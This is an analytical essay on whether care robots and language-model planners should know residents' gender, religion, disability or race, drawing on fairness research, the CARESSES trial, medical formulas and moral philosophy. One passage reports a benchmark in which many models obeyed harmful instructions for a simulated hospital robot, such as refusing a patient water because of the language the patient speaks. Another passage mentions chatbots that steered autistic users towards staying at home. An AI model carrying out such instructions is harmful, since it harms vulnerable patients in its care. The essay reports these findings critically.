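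Their first demonstration uses invented data on 2,000 job applicants. Past employers had hired purely on experience. Men averaged 11 years of it and women 5. Women also had longer hair, which had never affected hiring. The researchers applied an existing method of this kind to equalise hiring rates without giving the program anyone's gender. It nearly equalised them by favouring long hair. Several women with at least 12 years' experience, who would have been hired under the old practice, were rejected because their hair was short. Several long-haired men were hired despite having too little experience.

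Because no real employer would use hair length to choose staff, Lipton and colleagues repeated the test with about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so the researchers added discrimination by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections in the data. The other information predicted gender only slightly better than chance, but the blind method still changed the decisions for 43 applicants in the test data from admission to rejection. Five of them were women whose other characteristics resembled those of male applicants.

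*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that the method favours applicants in fields that more women have chosen in the past, such as human-computer interaction, over those in male-dominated fields such as machine learning. A woman who applies to work on machine learning is at a disadvantage because few women did so before her.

Lipton and colleagues also prove that a program with access to the attribute can do at least as well. Suppose it must select a fixed share of each group. The most accurate rule takes the people in each group who are most likely to qualify:

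select if P(qualified | x, a) ≥ t(a),

where t(a) is a threshold for group a. A blind rule that selects the same shares either chooses the same people or passes over someone likelier to qualify in favour of someone less likely. In the admissions data, the original model admitted women at 71.4 per cent of the men's rate. The blind method could raise this to 77.6 per cent at most. Separate thresholds reached 78.3 per cent with the same accuracy, and almost 100 per cent if accuracy fell by less than 1 per cent.

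The proof requires the developer to know the probabilities exactly, which is hard for small groups. It also measures accuracy against past decisions, which may be biased. In the admissions test, a quarter of the women's successes had been deliberately falsified. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that biased records remain an open problem and that their results do not directly cover other definitions of fairness.

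A care robot could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the manufacturer trains it to complete as many requests for disabled residents as for others, but doesn't tell it who is disabled when it is in use. It might learn to wait longer for anyone with a wheelchair or walking stick to finish speaking, and the average for disabled residents might then look fine. But a wheelchair user who speaks quickly would sit through pointless silences, and the robot would still interrupt a man whose stroke affected only his speech.

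### Whether models can tell when a difference matters

Someone still has to judge when a difference is relevant. If a language model directs the robot, the model may have to do this. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) tested models for difference awareness, the ability to treat groups differently where the difference is relevant.

The researchers wrote eight benchmarks of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. Four have factual answers and cover the religions of different countries, the make-up of occupations, American discrimination law, and religious persecution as grounds for asylum. The other four depend on values that the researchers state openly. They cover which assumption about a person is more harmful, which phrase is more harmful, which groups need extra help to enter an occupation, and who may use or present a culture's customs. In one legal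 question, a clothing shop bans employees from wearing anything on their heads. The model has to recognise that the shop may refuse a baseball cap but must make allowance for a hijab.

In half of the questions in each benchmark, the right answer singles out one group. Let A be the number of these for which the model picks the right group, B the number for which it picks the wrong one, and C the number for which it says that the groups are alike. In the other half, the groups should get the same treatment. Let D and E be the numbers for which the model wrongly picks the first or the second group. The two scores are

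DiffAware = A ÷ (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A ÷ (A + D + E).

DiffAware is the share of relevant differences that the model identifies. CtxtAware falls when the model also distinguishes between groups where no difference matters. Either score can mislead on its own. A model that always singles out a group, and picks the right one whenever there is one, gets a perfect DiffAware of 1 but a CtxtAware of 0.5. A model that identifies one relevant difference and otherwise answers "the same" gets a perfect CtxtAware but a DiffAware of 0.001.

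Most earlier tests could not detect this problem. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and report that 32 were difference-blind, meaning that a model could get a perfect score by ignoring group membership. The figure of 32 includes some benchmarks twice because they have several parts. If each benchmark is counted once, 30 of the 37 contain such a test.

The researchers tested ten models from 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two popular older benchmarks but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had higher CtxtAware scores, but not higher DiffAware scores. A care home therefore cannot assume that a more capable model will be better at noticing when a resident needs different treatment.

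Wang and colleagues tested four debiasing prompts from earlier research on three of the larger models. One prompt tells the model to imagine the question with all protected characteristics removed. The prompts worsened DiffAware scores in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation said, when told to be fair, that neither men nor women were. Prompts that encouraged difference awareness raised DiffAware on the value-based questions but generally lowered CtxtAware.

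These benchmarks consist of multiple-choice text questions and don't test robots. Half of them are explicitly about the United States, and people can reasonably reject some of the values behind them, such as support for affirmative action. None covers how long a robot should wait for an answer or when it should bring lunch. They do show that a line such as "treat all residents equally" in a robot's prompt could plausibly make it less likely to accommodate anyone.

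### Deciding first whether a difference is relevant

Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) that models can often recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is an easier rule to apply. In their two-step method, the model must state whether group membership matters in the situation before it answers the question. In October 2026 they reported results for ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on the four value-based benchmarks. The two-step method had the highest DiffAware score in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark. The alternatives included answering directly, reconsidering an answer to remove bias, and seeing two solved examples first.

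To test their explanation, the researchers searched seven open models for neurons whose activity changed when the first step's answer changed. Switching off 100 of these neurons in each layer lowered the models' scores by 14.2 percentage points on questions where a difference mattered, compared with 1.4 points for random neurons. But the researchers had found these neurons by inserting one answer or the other into the prompt. Switching them off may only have stopped the models from using the inserted answer, so this is weak evidence about how models reason when the prompt doesn't include one.

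The first step was also often wrong. Group membership mattered in exactly half of the questions, but Llama 3 8B answered that it mattered in at least 98.9 per cent of them on every benchmark. When a model almost always gives the same answer, the first step mainly pushes it towards treating groups differently. Zhang and colleagues tested how much the first step matters by replacing the model's first-step answer with the correct one or its opposite. The table gives the percentage of all questions that GPT-5.6 Luna then answered correctly. Always answering "the same" would score 50.

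| Benchmark | Direct answer | Two steps | Correct first step supplied | Wrong first step supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 57.1 | 68.9 | 72.8 | 66.6 |
| Harmful phrases | 59.5 | 68.9 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| Help to enter occupations | 60.4 | 51.9 | 85.9 | 27.0 |
| Use of a culture's customs | 67.9 | 60.5 | 82.3 | 49.6 |

The two-step method helped on the first two benchmarks and hurt on the other two. On questions about help with entering occupations, GPT-5.6 Luna recognised 90 per cent of the relevant differences instead of 77, but its accuracy on the questions that called for equal treatment fell from about 44 to 14 per cent. The count of 28 wins out of 40 leaves out this drop because it covers only the questions where a difference matters.

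A correct first step helped a lot on the last two benchmarks but hardly at all on harmful phrases, where Qwen3-8B did slightly better with the wrong first step. The labels used in that step may be part of the reason. The model must choose between "liberty" and "difference", named after two principles of the philosopher John Rawls, and neither label helps much in deciding which of two insults is worse.

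These are also text tests, so they can only suggest what a robot's planner would do. A nurse could supply the first step by recording that a stroke matters when the robot times its questions but not when it hands out newspapers. That might greatly improve the planner's choices on some tasks, but on others the planner might have the right information and still fail to use it. For something as simple as a pause, the nurse could set the timer directly.

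## What a care robot does better and worse when it knows

Text benchmarks measure a model's answers, not whether anyone receives better care. The project that came closest to testing this directly is CARESSES (Culture-Aware Robots and Environmental Sensor Systems for Elderly Support), an international project that took robots into care homes in England and Japan in 2019. One version of its robot started with information about each resident's cultural background, and another started without it.

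### The CARESSES trial

*Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots* (2018) explains why the project wanted such a robot. Existing assistive robots could work out what to do, but they followed the same rigid recipes for every place, person and culture. In nursing, adapting care to a patient's culture was already an established field with its own journals.

*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) reports results for 33 residents of nine care homes. Fifteen residents described themselves as primarily English, 15 as Indian and three as Japanese. Cultural background overlaps with race and religion, though it is not itself a protected attribute. Fourteen of the 33 were Hindu, so telling a robot that a resident was Indian probably also gave it a good clue to her religion.

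The researchers randomly assigned residents to an informed robot (12 people), an uninformed robot (11) or their usual care without a robot (10). Both robots were Peppers, humanoids about four feet tall. Over two weeks, each resident with a robot had six sessions of up to three hours, in which it chatted, played music and videos, offered games and placed calls to relatives. It stayed in one spot and could not give physical help. The team also left out medicine reminders because of ethical concerns. The trial therefore tested the robot as company and provides little evidence about help with meals or dressing.

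The table shows average scores before and after the two weeks, except for cultural competence, which the residents themselves rated after one week and after two.

| Measure | Informed robot | Uninformed robot | No robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional wellbeing (0–100) | 83.0 → 89.3 | 74.2 → 74.9 | 82.8 → 67.6 |
| Daily activities free of emotional limits (0–100) | 86.1 → 90.3 | 87.9 → 60.6 | 73.3 → 53.3 |
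| Overall mental health (0–100) | 77.6 → 78.4 | 73.5 → 68.0 | 76.2 → 63.3 |
| Loneliness (8–32, higher is worse) | 14.9 → 14.3 | 18.8 → 17.2 | 15.7 → 16.5 |
| Robot's cultural competence (0–28) | 20.8 → 22.4 | 19.5 → 21.3 | – |

People with the informed robot fared significantly better in emotional wellbeing than those with usual care (p = .019), as did the two robot groups combined (p = .031). But while scores rose 6 points with the informed robot, they fell 15 points among the ten people without a robot, and that fall accounts for most of the gap. The spread of scores in the group without a robot more than doubled, which suggests that a few people got much worse. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some of them may have been upset at seeing neighbours receive a robot they wanted.

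Emotional wellbeing was also the only one of 12 outcomes on which the informed robot differed significantly from usual care. Even if the robot had no effect, 12 independent tests would have a 46 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of producing at least one significant result. These outcomes overlap, so the figure would differ, but a single significant result in 12 is weak evidence.

### Informed against uninformed

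The trial found no significant advantage for the informed robot over the other robot, which is the comparison that bears on withholding knowledge. Papadopoulos and colleagues report p = .065 for overall mental health and p = .066 for limits on daily activities, both above the usual threshold of .05. The first figure is uncertain because a table in the same article gives it for the informed robot against usual care, while the text gives p = .054 for that comparison. The two figures may have been swapped, but both are above the threshold.

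For emotional wellbeing, the article reports no direct test between the two robots. Average scores rose by 6.3 points with the informed robot and 0.7 with the uninformed one, a difference of 5.6 points. The trial was far too small to detect such a difference reliably. Suppose the changes in individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 5.6, each group would need

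2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15 ÷ 5.6)² ≈ 113 people.

CARESSES had 12 and 11. Its results are compatible with a worthwhile benefit from the information, and also with none.

The robots differed most in their effect on limits in daily activities, where the score of the group with the uninformed robot fell by 27 points. That scale has three yes-or-no questions, so the group's eleven people gave 33 answers each time, and the fall is a net change in nine of them. Scores also fell by 20 points among people without a robot, so the uninformed robot may only have failed to prevent a decline that was happening anyway.

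Residents rated the two versions almost equally, giving the informed robot about one point more for cultural competence on a 28-point scale. Between the first and second week, total scores rose by 1.6 points for the informed robot and 1.8 for the other, although the article's discussion reports a greater improvement for the informed robot.

### What else differed between the robots

Even if the informed robot had clearly done better, that would not have shown that the information itself helped, because the two versions differed in three ways. The informed robot had the resident's cultural background. It also loaded a detailed knowledge base for that culture, while the other had a more limited, generic one. Finally, it generalized from residents' answers. If a resident said that he liked sumo wrestling, it raised its estimate that he would like other aspects of Japanese culture, while the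 uninformed robot stored the answer but inferred nothing else from it.

The uninformed robot guessed, so it did not start from a neutral position either. It might bow to an English resident and ask whether he enjoyed Bollywood films. The researchers wanted it to be less culturally competent, but not so much that it might do harm. Both robots adapted to the individual in the second week, which would have narrowed any difference between them.

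A cleaner trial would give both robots the same knowledge base and way of learning, but tell only one of them the resident's background. It would also need a third robot that spent its first ten minutes asking what the resident likes. A care home can always ask, so the useful comparison is between a robot that knows the resident's background and one that has asked a few good questions.

### Culture as a first guess

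CARESSES classified residents as English, Indian or Japanese. In *Redefining culture in cultural robotics*, Ornelas, Smith and Mansouri object to the widespread practice of treating culture as national culture because it ignores subcultures, hides differences within a culture, and leaves out refugees and stateless people. A Tamil Christian and a Punjabi Sikh might both call themselves Indian, and one knowledge base would have to serve both.

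The designers answer that the national profile is only a starting point. *The CARESSES study protocol* (Papadopoulos, Hill and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that may begin by offering an American a chat about baseball, but will bring up rugby more often once he says he prefers it. Residents also chose their own cultural label, so nobody inferred it from their passport or face.

A simplified version of this kind of learning shows how fast the label loses its influence. Let g be the share of a group who like some activity, and let the robot treat that figure as worth k of the resident's own answers. After n answers, of which y were "yes", its estimate is

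(k × g + y) ÷ (k + n).

With g = 0.8 and k = 4, the robot's estimate starts at 80 per cent. Four refusals lower it to 40 per cent, and 12 lower it to 20. The label matters most on the first day and very little after a few weeks, when the robot has better evidence.

Guessing and then correcting the guess from the resident's response works well in conversation, where a mistake means only a dull minute about baseball. It works less well if the resident is too polite to object or the robot mishears him, because the robot then doesn't correct its guess. It fails when even one mistake matters, as with a meal that the resident's religion forbids. Generalizing from sumo to Japanese culture is also inference, so a policy that allows disclosure but forbids inference would require switching that function off.

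Later work has not repeated the comparison. *Enhancing LLM-Based Human-Robot Interaction with Nuances for Diversity Awareness* (Grassi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa, 2024) describes a system that uses language models to adapt conversation to factors including age, gender and culture, but leaves the assessment of users' experience to future studies. A randomised trial in Japan, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, found that loneliness fell and wellbeing improved among older people who received a social robot, but it did not test whether a robot helps more when it has information about its user. The effect was smaller than in Western trials. The researchers suggest that Japanese people may suppress feelings such as loneliness more, an explanation that again treats nationality as culture.

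A talking robot needs to know one part of a person's culture, their language. Ahmad, Ahmad and colleagues, who studied care robots for older adults in Pakistan, stress that the robot must be able to communicate in Urdu. But someone can also use a patient's language against them. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 72 language models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot. One instruction was to refuse a patient water because the patient spoke a foreign language. Across all the instructions, the models' responses violated medical ethics 54.4 per cent of the time on average, though newer models did better and the Claude models averaged 13.5 per cent.

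That test measures obedience, so it doesn't show how knowing an attribute affects the robot. Withholding the attribute would not have blocked the instruction about water, because the instruction named the patient and gave the reason. Withholding might block a general order to serve foreign-language speakers last, since the robot would have to work out who they were, but any robot that can hold a conversation could do that easily.

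### Disability: mostly a need, sometimes a diagnosis

Of the three attributes, disability most affects what a robot should physically do. Researchers in dementia care largely agree that the robot has to adapt to each person. *Use of a Humanoid Robot in Supporting Dementia Care* concludes that Pepper should suit their background, preferences, and cognitive and functional level, including in how it communicates.

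*An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (2026) describes a robot that uses what it knows about people when it talks with them about their memories. Before each turn, the software adds the person's profile to the language model's prompt, which covers personal information, meaningful activities, emotional triggers and care preferences. It also adds the picture on display, the person's last remark, and an estimate of their mood from face and voice. These inputs determine whether the robot should support, affirm, elaborate or guide, and how much it should help the person tell the story.

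The robot needs to know how much help a person requires today. It can't learn this from the word "dementia" alone, because the word covers both people who forget names and people who can no longer follow a sentence. A resident's pauses are also a better guide to pace than the diagnosis.

A robot needs even more specific information to help people who use mobility aids. Some wheelchair users can stand for a few seconds to move to a bed, and others cannot bear any weight. To help with a transfer, a robot would need to know whether the person can stand, which side is stronger and whether a hoist is needed. A physiotherapist's assessment would supply this more reliably than the label or the resident, who may overestimate his strength. The robot must also leave a walking frame within its owner's reach, even if the frame blocks the most direct route. It needs to know whose frame it is to do this,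 but not why he uses one.

Distance is easier, because the resident can usually decide. In CARESSES, researchers placed the robot within three feet of the resident, who could then say how close it should stay. When GPT-3.5 was asked to predict the distance, it picked "far" only for autistic people, but a robot doesn't need that prediction if the resident can tell it where to stay. Defaults can meet some of the remaining needs. For example, a robot that always announces itself when it enters helps a blind resident without having to know he is blind.

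Some residents cannot tell a robot what they want, so the information has to come from relatives, staff or the robot's own observation. The CARESSES trial provides no evidence about these residents because it admitted only people with no more than mild cognitive impairment.

Sometimes a list of needs is not enough and the diagnosis itself helps, because nobody can write down in advance every sign that a diagnosis might explain. Slurred speech and a drooping face are warning signs of a stroke. A robot with no record of a man's earlier stroke might raise the alarm every morning, even though he has looked and sounded that way for years. Mood software could similarly mistake his weak facial muscles for sadness.

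But knowing the diagnosis can also mislead the robot. Doctors and nurses call it diagnostic overshadowing when a clinician blames a new symptom on a condition the patient already has. If the robot attributes all slurred speech to the old stroke, it may miss a second one. The best safeguard is a record of how this man has normally spoken since the old stroke, so that the robot can call a nurse when his speech changes.

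### Religion: a reason to ask

Religion affects what a resident may want to eat, when she takes medicine, who sees her undressed and when she would rather be left alone. Ahmad and colleagues list faith, family values and everyday routines among the things that care robots for Pakistani households should reflect. But a resident's religion is a poor guide to her own practice. In a Pew Research Center survey of India published in 2021, 44 per cent of Hindus described themselves as vegetarian, so a robot that assumed all Hindus there were vegetarian would have been wrong about more than half of them.

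Fasting is even harder to predict, and a wrong guess can do more harm. The EPIDIAR study, published in 2004, surveyed more than 12,000 people with diabetes in 13 countries with large Muslim populations. About 79 per cent of Muslims with type 2 diabetes fasted for at least 15 days of Ramadan, compared with 43 per cent of those with type 1. Severe episodes of low blood sugar were several times as frequent during Ramadan as in other months.

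A care-home robot that hasn't been told a resident is fasting will give her useless lunchtime reminders to take her tablet. If it has been told only that she is Muslim, it may drop the reminder even when she is not fasting and needs the tablet. The robot should not work out a new schedule itself, since a doctor or pharmacist may have to change the dose or the drug as well as the time. It needs the schedule they have approved and a way for the resident to tell it that she has broken her fast that day.

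Before Ramadan begins, someone still has to ask a Muslim resident whether she plans to fast, while there is time to review her medicines. Knowing her religion helps staff decide what to ask and when. Staff could instead ask every resident on arrival whether they fast on certain days, avoid any foods or have times when they do not want to be disturbed. This takes a few minutes per resident, and it also identifies the Orthodox Christian who fasts in Lent and the atheist who skips breakfast, whom staff would miss if they asked only Muslims.

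Asking aloud also suits a coaching robot. *LLM-enhanced Interactions in Human-Robot Collaborative Drawing with Older Adults* (2025) cites Spitale and colleagues, who argue that a robotic wellbeing coach should ask follow-up questions and not assume things without checking with the person.

A robot with good manners can partly protect people's modesty without knowing their religion. If it knocks, waits for an answer and keeps its camera off until then, it protects a woman who covers her hair, and anyone else who might be getting dressed. The woman may also have wishes that only she can state, such as that the robot store no image of her without her headscarf.

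Prayer is harder to handle with general good manners. The times of the five daily Muslim prayers move with the sun, so a fixed "do not disturb" hour would soon be wrong. A robot could follow a published timetable, but only if someone had set it to do so for this resident, and that setting would reveal her religion to anyone who saw it. Without the setting, a robot that watches for falls might call for help when it finds her kneeling with her forehead on the floor, but the setting might also make it ignore a real fall at prayer time. The robot could reduce that danger by speaking to her if she has not got up after some minutes. That rule does not depend on her religion and would work just as well for someone doing yoga.

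### Gender: preferences and prescriptions

Many people care about the gender of whoever washes them or helps them use the toilet. England's care regulator, the Care Quality Commission, expects providers to make every reasonable effort to respect these preferences. But providers cannot infer a resident's preference from the resident's own gender. One woman may accept only female carers, another may not mind, and a man may prefer a woman or another man.

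A robot has no gender apart from the one its voice or shape suggests, and some residents may find it less embarrassing than any human carer. But a person may be watching through its cameras, as with the remote operators of the NEO humanoid. In that case the operator's gender matters more than the robot's. A resident who refuses male carers may well object to a male operator, but she can't do so if the home doesn't tell her he is there.

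Physical help can depend on the resident's body, but the robot needs more specific information than "man" or "woman". To bring the right urine bottle, it needs to know which type the resident uses. If the resident is trans, a robot that relies on gender may get this wrong, along with some medical matters.

Some drugs act differently in women and men. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration told manufacturers to halve the recommended dose of the sleeping pill zolpidem for women, who clear it from the body more slowly. Eight hours after a standard 10-milligram dose, about 15 per cent of women and 3 per cent of men still had enough in their blood to impair driving. Greenblatt and colleagues disputed the change in 2019, arguing that women's higher blood levels had not been shown to put them at greater risk.

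The doctor who prescribes the drug has a good reason to use sex to estimate how fast a resident's body clears it, because the resident cannot report that speed and measuring it in every patient would be impractical. A robot that reminds a woman to take five milligrams has no such reason, because the dose already reflects her sex. If the robot also helps her out of bed in the morning, a note that she took a sleeping pill would be more useful than her sex, since the pill could make anyone unsteady.

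It is hard to find any need in conversation for which gender is a proxy. A robot that chose topics by gender would rely on group averages, when it could ask the resident what she likes to talk about.

### When race stood in for a measurement

Medicine has put such attributes into formulas for longer than robotics has, and the best-known case is the estimate of kidney function. Doctors usually base it on creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. The result is roughly the volume of blood, in millilitres, that the kidneys filter each minute. A widely used 2009 equation multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black.

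The equation adjusted for race because, in the data used to develop it, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured kidney function. The evidence was poor for the common explanation that Black people had more muscle, which produces creatinine. The equation applied the average difference to every Black patient, whether muscular or frail.

This made Black patients' kidneys look healthier, which could delay treatment. In the United States, a patient can start building up waiting time for a transplant once the estimate falls to 20. If the equation gives 18 before the adjustment, a white patient qualifies, but a Black patient with the same age, sex and creatinine gets 18 × 1.159 = 20.9 and does not.

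In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation for estimating kidney function that leaves out race. Since 2023, the US transplant network has required hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the old equation had disadvantaged.

The equation was still inaccurate after race was removed. Inker and colleagues, who developed the new version, compared both versions with direct measurements. The old one overestimated kidney function by a median of 3.7 in Black patients and 0.5 in others. The new one underestimates it by 3.6 in Black patients and overestimates it by 3.9 in others. Estimates improved for both groups when the researchers added cystatin C, a second blood marker that depends less on muscle. Race had been a rough substitute for something a laboratory could measure. The new equation still includes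 sex, partly for the same reason, so the debate about using such substitutes continues.

In cancer screening, however, knowing a person's race can improve predictions. In 2024 Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson studied the risk of colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults in the southern United States. A family history of the disease is normally an important warning sign, but it predicted cancer less well for Black participants than for white ones. A likely reason is that their family history records are less reliable, for instance because relatives had less access to diagnosis. An algorithm that didn't use race gave "no family history" the same weight for everyone, and so underestimated Black participants' risk. When the researchers added race, the algorithm predicted Black participants' risk more accurately and classified more of them as high-risk, which could give them better access to screening.

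In this algorithm, race indicated how far to trust a patient's family history and was not a proxy for biology. Better family records would make the adjustment unnecessary, but they do not exist yet, and asking does not help when a patient was never told about a relative's cancer.

Robots have data of uneven quality too. Suppose a care-home robot reports any resident who leaves more than a fifth of its questions unanswered, as a possible sign of depression. Its speech recognition picks up 95 per cent of most residents' answers, but only 70 per cent of those from the man who speaks slowly. He answers every question, and the robot still records 30 per cent as unanswered and reports him. The correction is

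true share answered = recorded share ÷ share of answers the robot picks up,

which for him gives 0.70 ÷ 0.70, or 100 per cent.

A robot that has a record of his speech impairment could apply an average correction for people with speech impairments, as the cancer algorithm did with race. That would be better than no correction, but it would overcorrect for a resident whose impairment is slight. The home could instead measure how many of his own answers the robot picks up, so the software would not need the diagnosis. But a nurse would then have to listen to recordings of his conversations, and he might mind that more than a line about his speech in the robot's profile.

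## Whether taking an attribute into account is itself a wrong

A note about the slow speaker's stroke could help the robot serve him better, but it could also mark him out from the other residents. Both noticing a difference and ignoring it can stigmatize people or hold them back. The legal scholar Martha Minow called this the dilemma of difference in *Learning to Live With the Dilemma of Difference* (1985) and developed the idea in *Making All the Difference* (1990).

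Minow's main examples come from American schools, where reformers in the 1970s sought equality in opposite ways, some through different treatment and others through less of it. In 1974 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of Chinese-speaking children in San Francisco who were falling behind in classes taught only in English. The ruling encouraged programmes that took such children out of the ordinary classroom for part of the day. Meanwhile, parents of disabled children objected to separate teaching and asked for places in ordinary classrooms.

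During Ramadan, if the robot treats the Muslim woman in the care home like everyone else, it will bring her a meal at noon that she can't eat. If it treats her differently, she may eat alone after sunset, from a tray that everybody recognises as hers. Minow traces this dilemma to an unstated norm. The woman is "different" only in comparison with residents who eat at noon, and the home built its timetable around them. If any resident could order a hot meal until ten at night, her late supper would not stand out, and the robot would need to know only when she wanted to eat.

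But keeping the kitchen open late costs money, and she would still need halal food. If she is the only one who always orders supper just after sunset, anyone who reads the orders can guess why. Changing the norm makes the attribute necessary less often, but it is still sometimes necessary.

### Treating residents as individuals

A common objection to using an attribute is that it reduces a person to a member of a group. Several US Supreme Court justices have argued on this ground that the government should ignore race. Eidelson (2020), in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, accepts their principle that people deserve to be treated as individuals but denies that their conclusion follows.

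Eidelson first set out his account in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013). He argues that people are individuals in the morally important sense because they are autonomous, meaning that they can reflect and choose, and so partly make their own lives. To respect someone's individuality, anyone who judges her must therefore give reasonable weight to the available and relevant evidence of her own choices, and any prediction about her must leave room for her to choose otherwise. Neither condition requires ignoring a true and relevant fact. In his example, an employer rejects an applicant over an old conviction despite obvious evidence that the applicant has turned his life around. The applicant can complain that the employer ignored what he has made of himself.

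Suppose a Muslim resident has told the robot that she doesn't fast because of her diabetes. The robot ignores her choice if it skips her lunch anyway because her profile contains the word "Muslim", but not if it uses her religion only as a reason to ask, before Ramadan, what she plans to do. The condition about predictions matters for an autistic resident who has turned down the singing group ten times. The robot may expect another refusal, but it should still invite him now and then.

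Eidelson also argues that respect can require taking an attribute into account. An admissions committee might treat a student's contacts with professors as a sign of initiative. But professors reply more readily to white men, so a committee that ignores race and gender will overrate the initiative of white men and underrate everyone else's. Similarly, a robot that stops listening after three seconds can mistake the slow speaker's silence for a refusal if it has no information about his speech.

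This argument assumes that the decision-maker can weigh a label alongside other evidence. Eidelson accepts that a racial inference is disrespectful when it displaces evidence of the person's own choices. The chatbots that steered autistic users towards staying at home may have let the label displace such evidence. If a robot's planner does the same, withholding the label could be the most practical way to make it consider a resident's choices, even though respect doesn't require withholding it in principle.

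### When a belief wrongs someone

In *Doxastic Wronging*, Basu and Schroeder (2018) argue that a belief ("doxastic" means "concerning belief") can wrong the person it is about, apart from anything the believer does because of it. In their main example, a recovering alcoholic has been sober for eight months. He drinks nothing at a reception, but another guest spills wine on his sleeve. His wife smells it when he gets home and concludes that he is drinking again. He is hurt, and an apology for not asking him first, or for letting her suspicion show, would not satisfy him if she still believed he was drinking. Basu and Schroeder infer that the belief itself wronged him.

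In the care home, a nurse might take the slow speaker's pauses as a sign of dementia. His mind is clear and he has spent months relearning to speak, so he could resent her belief even if she is kind and brings him everything he asks for.

The difficulty is that the evidence may support such a belief. Basu and Schroeder answer that moral considerations affect how much evidence a belief needs, so a belief that wrongs someone is always one that the believer was not justified in holding. A designer can build something similar into a robot's decisions. Suppose that wrongly skipping a resident's lunch is ten times as bad as wrongly bringing a tray to someone who is fasting. If the probability that she is fasting is p, the robot should skip lunch only if

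10(1 − p) < p,

which means that p must be above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. A name, a refused pork dish and a greeting made it 86 per cent likely, in the earlier example, that a resident was Muslim. The probability that she is fasting is lower still, so the robot should bring the tray or ask.

Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, see the appeal of the wine example but reject the conclusion drawn from it. Suppose the wife's confidence that her husband is drinking rises from 10 to 80 per cent, but she never quite believes it. He would be offended for much the same reason as if she did. A higher standard of evidence for outright belief does not explain his complaint, because she has no such belief, and if her confidence had stayed at 10 per cent she would have been ignoring relevant evidence. Enoch and Spectre think that any wrong lies in related conduct,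 such as failing to hear him out or to look for more evidence.

Their view suits a robot, since its planner works with probabilities and may never clearly "believe" anything, but the robot has many opportunities to ask. On either view, a robot that relies on what a resident has told it about her religion is much easier to defend than one that guesses from her clothes.

*Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) makes a stricter argument about gender. People have authority over what their own gender is, and a program that assigns them one disrespects that authority. Better evidence doesn't answer this objection, because even a correct guess makes a decision that belongs to the person. But the argument doesn't extend to every attribute. A man has no such authority over whether his legs will hold him, so a robot that helps him out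 of bed has to form its own estimate, whatever he tells it.

### Information outside its setting

A resident can also object to the robot having information about her gender, religion or disability that she willingly gave to someone else. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum explains why in her theory of contextual integrity, which she set out in 2004 and expanded in her 2010 book *Privacy in Context*. In her account, each setting has norms about who may pass what kind of information about whom to whom, and on what terms. A flow of information that breaks those norms violates privacy. She rejects a simple division of information into private and public.

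Suppose the woman tells a nurse about her fast so that a doctor can change the times of her tablets. She expects the nurse to share this only for her care. If the robot mentions the fast to her neighbour at dinner, or its manufacturer keeps the conversation to improve its products, the same information has gone to a different recipient on different terms. She could therefore be glad that the medicine software has this information but angry that the conversation software has it too.

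Nissenbaum's theory is harder to apply where norms have not settled, as with a robot in a bedroom. She starts from a setting's established norms, then asks whether a new practice serves the interests and values at stake, and the setting's purposes, better than those norms do. People may disagree about those purposes. A care home's manager may think it exists mainly to keep people safe, while a resident thinks of it as her home.

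Inference causes another problem, because a robot that sees a woman praying can guess her religion even though she hasn't disclosed it. The best answer is probably to treat the guess as a new flow of information, from the robot's camera to its profile of her. She let the robot in to bring her tea, and that permission doesn't cover recording her religion.

### What ignorance costs

In 1995 the Black historian John Hope Franklin gave a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington, the evening before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. The philosopher Tamar Gendler used the incident in a 2011 paper to show that avoiding such mistakes has a drawback.

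In a society structured by race, people absorb accurate information about which groups usually do which jobs. Gendler argues that someone who rejects racism must either fail to take in this information, and so ignore evidence, or take it in and spend effort controlling the associations it creates, and that her thinking suffers either way. Gendler cites an experiment by Tetlock and colleagues in which many people setting insurance premiums refused to use accurate figures on fire risk once they learned that the riskier neighbourhoods were mainly Black.

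A robot in a care home could face the same choice. Suppose 4 of the 100 residents are Black, as are 12 of the 20 carers on duty. Then 12 of the 16 Black people, or 75 per cent, are carers, compared with 8 of the 104 others, or 8 per cent. If a resident falls, a robot that uses race will find a carer sooner. It will also tend to mistake Black residents for staff, and might ask one to help lift the resident who fell.

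The home can avoid this choice by giving carers badges the robot can read. Once the robot has read a badge, it learns nothing more from race about who works there. Franklin made a similar point to the woman at the club, where all the attendants wore uniforms. The drawback Gendler describes is real, but it is greatest where better evidence is missing, and a care home can often supply that evidence.

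Part of the burden she describes is mental effort, which a robot doesn't have to make. But Christian and Mazor found that telling a model to ignore race or gender can distort its judgement too. Keeping the information from the planner avoids this distortion.

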